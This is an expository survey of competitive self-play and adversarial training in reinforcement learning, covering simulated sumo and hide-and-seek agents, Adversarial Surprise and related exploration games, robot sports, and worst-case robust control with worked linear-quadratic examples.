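In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) built four two-player contests in a physics simulator. Each player controls either a humanoid with 17 powered joints or a four-legged "ant" with 8.

| Contest | How to win |
|---|---|
| Run to Goal | Reach the opposite side first |
| You Shall Not Pass | One player must reach the other side, and the other must block it |
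| Sumo | Knock the opponent down or push it out of a round ring |
| Kick and Defend | One player must kick a ball into a goal, and the other must keep it out |

The winner usually receives 1,000 points and the loser −1,000, but the games are not strictly zero-sum. In sumo, both players receive −1,000 for a draw, so a player who only avoids the opponent does as badly as one who loses. A goalkeeper can earn up to 1,000 extra points for touching the ball and staying upright.

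No reward was tied to a particular technique, but the agents developed many. Humanoid blockers raised their arms, and runners learned to duck under them. Sumo humanoids adopted a stable stance and knocked opponents over with their heads. In one run, a wrestler learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. Kickers moved quickly left and right near the ball to fool the goalkeeper.

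A reward for winning was not enough to start this process, because a humanoid that moves at random almost never wins and so at first gets no useful signal. Bansal and colleagues therefore rewarded the agents at every step for basics such as standing up and moving forward. They gradually replaced this reward with the one for winning, usually within the first 10–15% of training.

Other agents received the early reward throughout training, to test whether it had produced the skills. They lost clearly to the agents whose reward had faded out. Their sumo players just stood and moved towards the centre of the ring, and their kicker tried to carry the ball into the goal, which a trained goalkeeper stopped easily.

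When each agent trained only against the newest version of its opponent, one side often pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Bansal and colleagues got better results by drawing older versions at random. They trained sumo agents with four ways of drawing opponents, then played the resulting agents against one another. The table gives each agent's average win and loss rates, and the remaining games were draws.

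| Versions used as training opponents | Humanoid: wins / losses | Ant: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Newest only | 25% / 53% | 34% / 41% |
| Newest 20% | 40% / 40% | 36% / 42% |
| Newest half | 63% / 17% | 36% / 41% |
| All versions | 35% / 54% | 50% / 32% |

The best choice of opponents depended on the agent's body. An untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, so an agent learns very little from playing against the earliest versions. An untrained ant stays on its feet and is a reasonable opponent in a small ring.

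After long training, agents also became too specialised against their opponent and did badly against agents from other runs. Training three policies together, each playing against all three and their past versions, produced much stronger humanoids but made little difference for ants.

Some of the skills carried over to a different task. Bansal and colleagues compared a humanoid trained in sumo with one trained only to walk, placing each in a simulated wind with no opponent. In the weakest wind, the wrestler stayed up for 372 steps on average and the walker for 179. In the strongest, the averages were 123 and 95. *Competitive Self Play*, OpenAI's summary of the work, describes the walkers as falling over immediately, which overstates the gap.

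### Six rounds of hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), one to three hiders play against one to three seekers in an area with randomly placed walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. The agents are round bodies that can move, grab objects and lock them in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An agent sees other agents and objects only if they are in its line of sight and within a 135-degree cone in front of it.

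A game of hide-and-seek lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores, which gives the hiders time to prepare. In each later step, every hider gets 1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. The reward is zero-sum between the teams, apart from a penalty of 10 for leaving the play area, and has no term for using boxes or ramps.

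All the agents used the same network, but each acted on its own observations. They trained by self-play with PPO, the policy-gradient method also used to train the FightLadder and Generals.io agents, and their behaviour went through six stages.

| Stage | New behaviour | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | From the start |
| 2 | Hiders build a shelter from boxes and walls and lock the boxes | 25 million |
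| 3 | Seekers push a ramp against the shelter and climb in | 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders first move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers use a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then ride the box to the shelter | 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes and ramps before building | Later |

These counts are approximate. In a separate timing test, the standard set-up took 132 million games, or 34 hours, to reach stage 4.

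Hiders also learned to divide the work, often each bringing one box to the building site. In the last stage, teams of two locked 25% more boxes during the preparation phase than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. The hiders' average reward still fell after they learned this defence, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock everything.

The sequence of stages depended on scale and variety. Runs that used a quarter as much data per update as the standard set-up, or less, never reached stage 4. With no walls and one agent per team, training produced only two stages, and the hiders ran away with boxes as movable shields. The part of the system that estimates future rewards had information about the whole area during training. When Baker and colleagues restricted it to what each agent could see, the seekers learned to use ramps, but the hiders did not learn to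 defend against them with the same amount of computing.

### Exploiting the physics engine

Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the final stage. Riding a box, which they call "box surfing", works because the simulator lets an agent move by applying a force to itself even when it isn't touching the ground. If the agent grabs the box it is standing on, the box moves with it.

Packt Hub lists three other exploits from OpenAI's account of the experiment. Without the penalty for leaving the area, hiders sometimes took a box and ran away with it endlessly. Hiders also learned to remove ramps from the area by exploiting how the simulator handles contact between objects. Seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at a certain angle.

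In one variant of the game, the seekers earned points for collecting food pellets, and the hiders lost the same number. Baker and colleagues hoped that the hiders would build a large shelter around the food. Instead, during the preparation phase, the hiders pushed the immobile seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes, a strategy that didn't need a fault in the simulator.

### Curiosity and transfer tests

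Competition is one way to get agents to develop skills without a reward for each skill. Another is curiosity, or intrinsic motivation, which rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. Baker and colleagues tested a simple form that gives a reward of 0.1/√N for a state visited N times, so the reward is 0.1 on the first visit and 0.01 on the hundredth.

The agent's behaviour depended on which features of the state were counted. When only box positions were counted, the agent moved around and pushed boxes a lot. When everything the hide-and-seek agents observe was counted, it moved boxes far less, presumably because almost any movement leads to a new state. A more advanced curiosity method did only slightly better with the full set of features. Curiosity therefore worked well only when a person chose the relevant features, which was unnecessary with competition.

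The amount of movement is a rough measure, since an agent can move boxes without purpose. Baker and colleagues therefore also tested whether the skills helped with new tasks, by training the hide-and-seek agents further on five of them. They compared these agents with agents pretrained by curiosity and agents with no pretraining.

| Test | Task | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls and predict how many went each way | Slightly worse than curiosity |
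| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order the agent must discover | Slightly better than both |
| Blueprint construction | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Enclose a cylinder with boxes | Same final score as untrained agents, but slower to learn |

The last result is the most surprising, because these agents had built shelters in millions of games. Stage 1 agents, which had never used a tool, also did about as well on the two building tasks as agents from later stages. But memory improved with training, and stage 6 agents did 20% better on lock and return than stage 1 agents.

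Baker and colleagues suggest that hide-and-seek taught the agents useful ways to represent what they see, but that the building skills they learned were too specific to the game to reuse. The tests therefore give only modest support to the idea that competition teaches general skills.

### Why an opponent works as a curriculum

Leibo and colleagues coined the word "autocurriculum" for a series of tasks that competing agents create for each other. An autocurriculum helps because policy-gradient methods learn from the difference between a result and what the agent expected. If a win counts as 1, a loss as −1, and the agent wins with probability w, the average size of this difference is 4w(1 − w). It is 1 for evenly matched players, 0.36 if one of them wins 90% of games, and 0.04 if one wins 99%. The average is the same for both players, so neither learns much from a very uneven contest.

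An agent that plays a copy of itself in a symmetric game always has an evenly matched opponent, however strong it becomes, whereas a fixed task may be too hard early in training and too easy later.

In games with separate roles, the two sides may be unevenly matched. If the blocker improves much faster than the runner, the runner hardly ever wins and gets little information about how to do better. Training against older versions of the blocker helps because some of them are weak enough for the runner to beat.

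Learning can also stop because the environment allows no further strategies. Once the hiders lock every object, the seekers have nothing left to climb on or ride. Baker and colleagues think their game is unlikely to produce more than its six stages.

One remedy is to keep changing the environment as well as the opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes MAESTRO, a method that stores past opponents and, for each one, a set of environments in which the learner did much worse against that opponent than it could have. MAESTRO then trains the learner on the pairings with the largest estimated shortfall. The hardest pairing need not combine the environment and opponent that are hardest on their own. During training, the laser-tag arenas gained more walls and the racing tracks gained more sharp turns.

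### Progress without a measure of exploitability

Baker and colleagues point out that reward is a poor measure of progress in self-play, because it can stay flat if both sides improve equally. Elo ratings show whether an agent beats earlier versions, but not whether it learned something new. Neither Baker and colleagues nor Bansal and colleagues measured how far their agents were from equilibrium. Gleave and colleagues later trained opponents against simulated fighters like those of Bansal and colleagues, whose policies were frozen, with the damaging results described in the section on Go.

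Each new strategy the seekers found during self-play showed that the hiders' previous defence was exploitable. Shelters kept the seekers out for about 75 million games, until the seekers learned to use ramps. The hiders' defence against ramps then worked for about 270 million games, until the seekers discovered box surfing. So a long period without a successful attack doesn't show that a strategy is close to equilibrium.

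### Competition between physical robots

Researchers have also used self-play to train robots that then compete in the real world. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained two small drones to race through gates. A drone earns 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it behind the opponent, and 50 for finishing a lap first. Both drones can score, so the game is not zero-sum.

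The usual training method rewards a single drone for progress towards the next gate. On tracks where obstacles forced a detour, drones trained this way never finished the three-lap test, because the reward discouraged them from moving away from the gate. Competitively trained drones won 91% of simulated races on average against drones trained with three other methods. They learned to block opponents. They also took fewer risks once the opponent had crashed, lowering their top speed from 9.9 to 8.7 metres per second.

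In real races against one of the weakest opponents, the competitive drone had a clear lead in two of three races but drew all three, because the opponent's erratic flying made the drone crash. As with KataGo, an opponent that plays badly can cause a failure if its behaviour differs enough from what the agent met in training.

Boxing is closer to a zero-sum Markov game. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStriker*, trained controllers for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, and ran them on two real robots. Random joint movements usually make a humanoid fall, so the training had several stages:

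1. A controller learned to copy about 30 minutes of recorded movements by professional boxers.
2. A second network compressed these movements into a code of 32 numbers, so that choosing a code produces a plausible boxing movement.
3. The agent learned to hit an opponent that stood still.
4. Two agents boxed each other by choosing codes. Each trained partly against an average of the other's past strategies, a neural-network form of fictitious play.

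A fighter loses when any part of its body other than its feet touches the ground. In simulation, the full method won 76% of bouts against an agent that had trained only against the latest opponent and had cycled between strategies. It won 98.5% of bouts against an agent that skipped the third stage, and every bout against one that controlled its joints directly.

Yin and colleagues argue that their method approaches an equilibrium, but they assume without testing that each update comes close to a best response. Their argument covers only movements that the code can produce, so it does not apply to an opponent who moves differently. The game they trained on was also not exactly zero-sum, because the training reward included a bonus for moving like the recorded boxers, which both fighters could earn at once.

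*From Hitter to Player* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) separates movement from strategy in humanoid table tennis. The humanoid first learned to return the ball to a chosen spot and practised in rallies against a copy of itself. With this skill frozen, a second network learned through self-play to pick one of nine target areas for each shot. In simulation, this network won 89% of points against a player that always aimed at the centre, 82% against one that aimed at random, and 73% against one that aimed away from its opponent. All the players had the same stroke, so its advantage came from the choice of target. These opponents followed fixed rules, so the results do not show how the strategy would do against an opponent trained to beat it. The real robot also played complete games against a recreational player.

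The strongest table-tennis robot is Sony AI's Ace, which its developers described in *Nature* in 2026. According to Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players*, Ace won three of five matches against elite players but lost both matches against professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports wins against seven ranked professionals between February and April 2026. Ace's control system uses model-free reinforcement learning, which does not imply self-play, so these wins are evidence for learned control but not for competition as a training method.

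Many other sports robots do not learn by competing. *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do* (2026) describes a single policy that moves, dribbles, traps and kicks on a real humanoid, but commands tell it which skill to use. *Learning Athletic Humanoid Tennis Skills from Imperfect Human Motion Data* (2026) had two copies of its policy play each other only as a test, with rallies of up to 25 shots, and left competitive training to future work.

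In *Physical Self-Play* (September 2026), the robotics company Skild AI reported that it had trained a humanoid to play football by self-play. The policy's only objective was to score, and it played against recent versions of itself. After 140 years of simulated play, it could dribble past a defender, shield the ball, tackle and get up after a fall. The company then transferred it to a real robot. The policy built on S1, a model already trained on human data, so it did not learn from competition alone. The announcement includes videos but no match scores, failure rates or comparisons with other training methods, so it is impossible to tell how well the robot plays or how much self-play contributed.

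## Adversarial Surprise: a contest between exploring and controlling

Hide-and-seek gave its agents a score to compete over. Many environments offer no score, or one so rare that an untrained agent never finds it. Unsupervised reinforcement learning trains an agent without any task reward, so that it already knows how to move around and affect its surroundings when someone gives it a task. During this training, the agent learns from a reward that it computes from its own observations, like the visit-count bonus that Baker and colleagues compared with hide-and-seek. Many such rewards measure surprise. If the agent's model gives an observation o the probability p(o), the surprise is −ln p(o). An observation with probability 1 has a surprise of 0, and one with probability 0.001 has a surprise of 6.9.

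### The noisy TV and the dark room

An agent rewarded for surprise seeks out unfamiliar places and learns about them until they stop being surprising. But some things never become predictable, such as Jürgen Schmidhuber's example of a television showing static. Every frame is new, so the agent can keep watching forever. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

The opposite reward, for low surprise, comes from neuroscience, where Karl Friston's free-energy principle holds that living things keep themselves in states they can predict. Glen Berseth and colleagues based a training method called SMiRL (surprise minimizing reinforcement learning) on this idea. It suits environments that become disorderly if the agent does nothing. In a calm environment, the agent can earn the reward by sitting in an empty room, which is known as the dark-room problem.

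Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, showed both failures in small games. In Tetris, where a growing pile of blocks is hard to predict, the surprise-avoiding agent learned to survive to the 200-step limit. In a static maze it stood still, while a surprise-seeking agent found the exit. On a 32 × 32 grid with randomly moving butterflies, the surprise-avoiding agent caught butterflies because each catch removed a source of randomness, and the surprise-seeking agent kept away from them.

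### One body, two policies

Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, made the two drives opponents. Two policies, Explore and Control, take turns steering a single body:

1. Explore steers for a fixed number of steps. It earns nothing for what the body observes during this turn.
2. Control steers for a fixed number of steps. At each step it receives ln p(o), the negative of the surprise. The model p is a simple one, fitted to what the body has observed so far in the episode, and it starts from scratch in the next episode.
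3. Explore receives the negative of Control's total, credited to the last step of Explore's turn.
4. The turns alternate until the episode ends.

The two policies therefore play the game

max over Explore, min over Control, of E[−Σ ln p(o_t)], summing over the steps of Control's turn

Suppose a lamp changes at random among four colours. Once the model has learned this, Control's reward is −ln 4, or −1.39, for each step spent facing the lamp and 0 for each step spent facing a blank wall. If the body faces the lamp for 16 scored steps, Control gets −22.2 and Explore gets 22.2. If Control turns the body to the wall, both get 0. Explore therefore gains nothing from noise that Control can easily escape, and has to find situations that Control cannot yet deal with. Control cannot stay in an empty room, because Explore keeps taking the body out of it.

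The policies take turns acting and their payoffs sum to zero, so this is a turn-based zero-sum game. Its state has to include the model p, because the reward for an observation depends on what came earlier in the episode. Both policies receive the model's parameters as input, but they observe only part of the environment, so the game also has imperfect information.

Only the second half of Control's turn counts towards the payoff, so Control can cross a noisy area to reach a quiet one without being penalized for the crossing. The turns can also differ in length. In the Atari experiments, Explore had 64 steps and Control had 128.

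### Noise within states and spread over states

Entropy is the average surprise when the model's probabilities are correct. Fickinger and colleagues analyse the game in a setting where one state can produce many different observations, but no two states can produce the same one. A room with a flickering screen is then a single state with many possible observations. In this setting, the entropy of the observations splits into two parts:

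H(observations) = average of H(observations within a state) over the visited states + H(states)

The first part is noise within states. The second is the spread of visits over states, which is largest when the agent visits all of them equally often. Good exploration means increasing the second part, but an agent that sees only observations can measure only the total.

An agent can move among four rooms. Three never change, and the fourth has a screen that shows one of 1,024 patterns at random, which is 10 bits of noise. An agent that divides its time equally gets 2.5 bits from noise and 2 from spreading its time across the rooms, or 4.5 in total, while one that never leaves the screen gets 10. An agent maximises the total by giving each room a share of its time proportional to 2 to the power of the room's noise in bits, which means spending 99.7% of its time at the screen. It minimises the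 total by staying in one of the unchanging rooms.

Fickinger and colleagues proved that the contest avoids both outcomes if Control can always reach a quiet state. They call a state with the least noise a dark room. They assume that, from every state, Control can reach some dark room with certainty in exactly T steps, where T is the length of its turn. The full proof also requires that the way back take at most T steps.

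Control can then always finish in a dark room, so Explore cannot change the noise term and can gain only by increasing the spread. If the body never came within T steps of some state s, Explore could do better by leaving it at s. Control would then finish in a dark room near s where it had never finished before, and the spread would rise. So when both play their best, every state lies within T steps of one that the body visits.

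This guarantee is weaker than a guarantee of visiting every state, and it weakens as Control's turn gets longer. The proof also assumes that Explore can choose any starting point for Control's turn, but a real Explore policy has to reach that point in a limited number of steps. The guarantee applies to the game's solution and doesn't show that training will find it.

### Grid rooms, Doom and Atari

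Fickinger and colleagues compared their method with four others, all trained without task reward. Random network distillation (RND) rewards surprise, measured as the agent's error in predicting the output of a fixed random network. SMiRL trains the agent to avoid surprise. The other two, asymmetric self-play and adversarially guided actor-critic, are also contests between two policies.

The first test used grids with four rooms, some empty and some with lights that changed colour at random. Adversarial Surprise visited all four rooms over the course of training, and more rooms per episode than the other methods. The lights distracted RND, while SMiRL stayed in empty rooms or turned to face a wall. Fickinger and colleagues designed these grids to match the setting of their theorem, so the test favoured their method.

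The second test used VizDoom, a research environment built on the shooting game *Doom*, in a scenario where the player moves sideways to dodge enemy fire. In the first 1,000 training steps, Adversarial Surprise reached every position, RND missed both ends of the line and SMiRL missed the right end. Fickinger and colleagues then scored the trained agents on the game's own reward, which none of them had trained on, and Adversarial Surprise scored highest.

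They did the same with four Atari games, and Adversarial Surprise beat all four baselines in *Berzerk*, *Assault* and *Space Invaders*. In *Freeway*, where the player crosses a busy road, SMiRL did best. Fickinger and colleagues explain that avoiding surprise there is nearly the same as not being hit by cars. In the other games, the SMiRL agent hid from enemies. Seeking novelty, though, often gets the player killed in games like these.

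The *Freeway* result did not hold in a later experiment. Hugessen and colleagues trained a surprise-avoiding agent on the same Atari game with a different learning algorithm, and it scored zero, while a surprise-seeking agent did well. Both results are possible because a player can also avoid the cars by never stepping onto the road, which scores nothing.

The Atari comparison is also less solid than it looks. Fickinger and colleagues describe the error bars on their published curves as covering five runs, but their appendix describes six runs per method, of which they compared only the best three to measure best-case performance. Leaving out the worst runs hides how often a method fails, which matters particularly for adversarial training because Hugessen and colleagues describe it as prone to instability.

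### From wandering to a locked door

To see how behaviours build on one another, Fickinger and colleagues used two rooms with a door between them, one dark and one full of flashing lights. The body starts in the noisy room with the door open, and the door's position changes every episode. Control steers for 32 steps, then Explore for 32, then Control again for 32. The behaviours appeared in this order:

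1. At first, the body wandered at random.
2. Control learned to find the door and go to the dark room.
3. Explore learned to return to the noisy room and go to the point farthest from the door, so that Control could not get out before the scored half of its turn.
4. Control learned to lock the body in the dark room during its first turn, which made it much harder for Explore to reach the lights.

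SMiRL can learn the second behaviour, going to the dark room, because it reduces surprise immediately. Locking the door helps only because an opponent will later try to leave. As in hide-and-seek, each new behaviour was a response to the other side's last one.

Explore succeeded by taking the body to the far corner, where Control could not reach a quiet state in time, which broke the theorem's assumption. Control responded by keeping the body behind a locked door, which reduced exploration because the body visited fewer places. In this environment, the policies learned more about control than about covering the state space.

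Another environment had a switch that stopped the lights from flashing. RND and asymmetric self-play never learned to press it, while SMiRL and Adversarial Surprise pressed it about equally often. When Fickinger and colleagues restarted the model p after each pair of turns instead of each episode, Adversarial Surprise pressed the switch more often than SMiRL. The body then had no familiar observations from earlier turns to return to, so it gained more by reducing the noise immediately.

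### Combining the two drives without an opponent

Hugessen and colleagues combine seeking and avoiding surprise without a contest, by letting a bandit algorithm choose one of the two at the start of each episode. The bandit's reward is the relative difference between the entropy the agent experienced and the entropy a random agent would experience, so it favours whichever objective has the larger effect. It chose to seek surprise in the maze and to avoid it in Tetris and on the large butterfly grid. This criterion does not always lead to useful behaviour. On a 10 × 10 butterfly grid, where both objectives changed the entropy by about the same amount, the bandit settled on seeking surprise, which makes the agent avoid butterflies.

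*A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains one network on both objectives. It criticises Adversarial Surprise for needing two policies that share neither parameters nor data, which makes learning less efficient.

Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, argue that a single reward can encourage both exploration and control. The reward is the expected surprise of the next state, minus the part that learning cannot remove and a further penalty for randomness. Television static earns nothing, because learning cannot reduce its surprise. An unexplored region earns a lot, but once the agent knows it, only the penalty is left, so the agent prefers less random states. Their direct estimate of what the agent could still learn came out near 10^−7, so the working version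 instead counts visits to the parts of the state that the agent controls. A person must choose what to count, which was also the weakness of curiosity in the hide-and-seek experiments. The tests cover only two small grids, so there is much less evidence for this method than for Adversarial Surprise.

### Who earns what in other exploration games

Three other methods also create a contest to make an agent explore, but the players earn their rewards for different things.

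| Method | One side earns | The other side earns | Zero-sum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Surprise | Explore: the surprise during Control's turn | Control: the negative of that surprise | Yes |
| Asymmetric self-play | Alice, who sets tasks: the extra time Bob needs | Bob, who does them: the negative of the time taken | No |
| Adversarially guided actor-critic | Actor: task reward plus a bonus for unpredictable actions | Adversary: accuracy in predicting the actor | Only the bonus |
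| PAIRED | Level designer and its ally: the learner's regret | Learner: its own score, which reduces the regret | Yes, measured by regret |

Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, had Alice set a task by performing it. Alice moves the body for a while and then stops, and Bob must either undo what Alice did or repeat it from the start. If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, the rewards, up to a scaling factor, are

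Bob: −t_B

Alice: max(0, t_B − t_A)

If Alice takes 10 steps and Bob takes 15, Alice earns 5 and Bob loses 15, so the payoffs do not sum to zero. Each episode has a time limit, and if Bob fails, t_B is set to the time Alice left him. With a limit of 80 steps, a task that Bob cannot do earns Alice 60 if it took her 10 steps and only 20 if it took her 30. Alice therefore does best by choosing the shortest task that Bob cannot yet do, which gives Bob gradually harder tasks.

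In equilibrium, Bob must know the fastest route between any two states. If Alice earned anything on some task, Bob would be slower than her there and could improve, so Alice must earn zero. If Bob were slow on a task that Alice never set, she could earn something by setting it and doing it quickly. The argument assumes finitely many states, no randomness, and an environment that Bob can reset or perfectly reverse.

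The scheme performed as well as a visit-count bonus in a hallway with 25 positions. When a simulated worm had to collect apples, the scheme earned rewards sooner than other exploration methods, though its final score was similar to the best of them. The benefit depended on how closely the self-play tasks resembled the real one. In a maze where the agent had to turn on a light, setting tasks by repetition worked poorly when the light was usually on already. Bob also learned little in Fickinger and colleagues' noisy rooms, because Alice could easily reach random states that he could not reproduce.

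Flet-Berliac, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Guided Actor-Critic*, trained an adversary to imitate the agent, which they call the actor. The actor receives the task reward plus a bonus for each action,

c · [ln π(a | s) − ln π_adv(a | s)]

where π is the actor's policy, π_adv is the adversary's prediction of it, and c shrinks during training. If the actor chooses an action with probability 0.5 where the adversary predicted 0.1, the bonus is 1.61c. The adversary learns more slowly than the actor, so it resembles a mixture of the actor's past policies, and the bonus pushes the actor away from its old habits.

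In a VizDoom maze where the goal was 270 steps away, the actor's average return was 0.96 after 4 million steps. Two curiosity methods were still at zero then and reached 0.95 after 6 million, while RND and two methods based on visit counts were still at zero after 10 million. In MiniGrid, a set of grid mazes, Flet-Berliac and colleagues combined the bonus with visit counts. When *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* (2022) tested the method on MiniGrid without the counts, it succeeded in only one environment under any of the settings tried. The counts therefore seem to account for much of the method's success in MiniGrid.

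In PAIRED, which Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, one policy designs levels for a learner to solve, and a second player, allied with the designer, attempts the same levels. The designer earns the ally's score minus the learner's, which estimates the learner's regret. If the designer earned points whenever the learner failed, it could build impossible levels. Under PAIRED's reward, an impossible level gives 0 − 0 = 0, and a trivial one gives 1 − 1 = 0. A level that the ally solves 80% of the time and the learner 30% gives 0.5, so the designer does best with levels that are solvable but that the learner has not mastered. At equilibrium, the learner's strategy minimizes its largest possible regret over all levels.

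### Payoffs that depend on the whole pattern of visits

In an ordinary Markov game, the total reward is a weighted sum of how often play visits each state and uses each action. Entropy is not such a sum. An agent that always stays in the same one of two rooms has an entropy of 0 bits, whichever room it is, but an agent that divides its time equally between them has an entropy of 1 bit. A visit to the left room therefore adds more entropy for an agent that is usually in the right one. Because a state has no fixed value, Shapley's operator and minimax-Q, which both rely on fixed state values, do not apply.

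Convex Markov games are games whose payoffs are curved functions of visit frequencies. Ian Gemp and colleagues defined them in 2024 and proved that they have equilibria. In *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games*, Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2025) gave the first proof that learners can reach an approximate equilibrium in the two-player zero-sum case, with each player following its own policy gradient and not seeing the other's policy.

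The proof requires each player's payoff to be concave in its own visit frequencies, meaning that mixing two patterns of visits never earns less than the average of their payoffs. Against a fixed opponent, a policy that no small change can improve is therefore optimal. But the opponent is also learning, and its best response could change abruptly when the first player's policy changes slightly. Kalogiannis and colleagues prevent this by subtracting a small multiple of the sum of squared visit frequencies from one player's payoff. That player then has a single best response, which changes only slightly when the opponent's policy changes slightly.

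With this penalty, one player can nearly finish its best response before each step the other takes, or the two can alternate steps of very different sizes. Either way, the number of samples grows polynomially in 1/ε, the number of states, the sum of the players' action counts and the effective horizon. The starting positions must cover every state, much as Daskalakis and colleagues required for ordinary Markov games.

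Adversarial Surprise does not meet the concavity condition. Explore's payoff, entropy, is concave, but Control's payoff is the negative of entropy. Control earns 0 by staying in either the left or the right room, but −1 bit by dividing its time equally between them. Each quiet room is a separate peak, and small improvements cannot take Control from one to the other. The convergence theorem therefore does not apply, and Fickinger and colleagues did not measure exploitability, so how close their trained policies came to equilibrium is unknown.

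### Two foragers who share what they find

Exploration can also be competitive without being zero-sum. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) studies two foragers on a line of sites. Both start at a site that gives a reward of 1 per step, and neither knows about a richer site at the other end. They split the reward whenever they are at the same site. A forager's strategy is its exploration rate, the probability that it takes a random step instead of heading for the best site it has found. The drawback of exploring is the time spent travelling without reward.

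The table lists the outcomes when the richer site is four steps away and gives a reward of 2.1. The effective horizon for rewards is 5,000 steps.

| Exploration rates | Combined reward | Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 for one forager, 0 for the other | 11,082 | Yes, with either forager exploring |
| 0.28 for both | 9,357 | Yes |
| 0 for both | 5,000 | No |

The game therefore has three equilibria with different values. Both foragers earn more when only one explores than when both do, because someone always collects the near reward and nobody has to share the far one. But when the foragers adjust their rates in small steps, 83% of starting points lead to the equilibrium where both explore. Unlike in a zero-sum game, the players also cannot combine strategies from different equilibria. If both play the strategy of the forager who stays, they earn only 5,000 in total.

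Wolfe and Plotkin then let each forager change its exploration rate on learning that the other had found the richer site. The only equilibrium left was one where both explore at a rate of 0.36 until one succeeds, after which the other stays at the near site. Their combined reward was 11,362, 21% more than when both explored without a signal. In a zero-sum game, a signal could not raise both players' payoffs. Here it helps both, but only if the richer site is attractive enough for someone to look for it. Otherwise, the equilibrium is for both to stay at the near site, and there is no signal.

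## Control against a worst-case disturbance

A controller is a policy that steers a physical system, such as an aircraft or a walking robot. It has to cope with wind, bumps and worn parts, much as the Control policy in the exploration game had to keep its surroundings predictable while an opponent disrupted them. When engineers treat these disturbances as the moves of an imaginary adversary trying to do the most harm, the design problem becomes a zero-sum Markov game. The equilibrium controller has the best worst-case performance over all the disturbances available to the adversary.

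The same game covers errors in the engineer's model of the system. If the model predicts a next state of x but the real one is 1.1x, the system behaves as though a disturbance had added 0.1x. Unexpectedly high friction acts like an extra force against the motion.

### The linear-quadratic game

In a linear-quadratic game, the next state is a linear function of the present state and both players' actions, and the costs are quadratic. Suppose the state x is a single number, such as how far a drone has drifted from its post. The controller picks a correction u and, at the same time, the adversary picks a push w. Then

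next state = x + u + w

Each step adds x² + u² − 4.2w² to a total that the controller tries to minimise and the adversary tries to maximise, over an unlimited number of steps and without discounting. The x² term penalises drift, the u² term penalises the controller's effort, and the −4.2w² term penalises the adversary's pushes.

Shapley's approach solves this game. Guess that a state x is worth px² for some number p. The players then face a one-step game with the payoff

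x² + u² − 4.2w² + p · (x + u + w)²

Setting the derivatives to zero gives u = −p · (next state) and w = (p/4.2) · (next state), so the next state is x/(1 + p − p/4.2). The payoff then equals the guessed px² when p = 1.75. The controller plays u = −0.75x, the adversary plays w = 0.18x, and each state is 0.43 times the one before. Applying the Shapley operator repeatedly from p = 0 gives 1, 1.57, 1.71 and 1.74, which approach the same solution.

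Neither player randomises, although they choose at the same time. A controller that mixes two corrections has a higher average cost than one that always uses their average, because the cost curves upward in u. The adversary's payoff curves downward in w as long as p is less than 4.2, so mixing doesn't help the adversary either.

Without an adversary, the best controller plays u = −0.62x, and p is 1.62. The adversary therefore makes the controller correct harder.

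In larger problems, x, u and w are lists of numbers, and matrices replace p and the penalty weights. The value is then xᵀPx, where the matrix P solves a Riccati equation that generalises the equation for p.

### The price of a push and H-infinity control

Lowering the penalty on the disturbance from 4.2 makes the adversary stronger. The table shows the equilibrium at several penalties. The last two columns give the total of x² + u², as a multiple of the starting x², when no adversary is present. In the last column, the model is also wrong, because the real next state is 1.5x + u.

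| Price of w² | p | Controller plays | Adversary plays | Cost if the model is right | Cost if the real state grows by half each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 1.62 | −0.62x | – | 1.62 | 6.22 |
| 10 | 1.67 | −0.67x | 0.07x | 1.63 | 4.73 |
| 4.2 | 1.75 | −0.75x | 0.18x | 1.67 | 3.57 |
| 2.5 | 1.88 | −0.88x | 0.35x | 1.81 | 2.87 |
| 2 (limit) | 2.00 | −1.00x | 0.50x | 2.00 | 2.67 |

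With a disturbance penalty of 4.2, the controller's cost is 3% higher than the ordinary controller's when the model is right and 43% lower when the model is wrong in this way. Lower penalties give more protection but raise the cost when the model is right.

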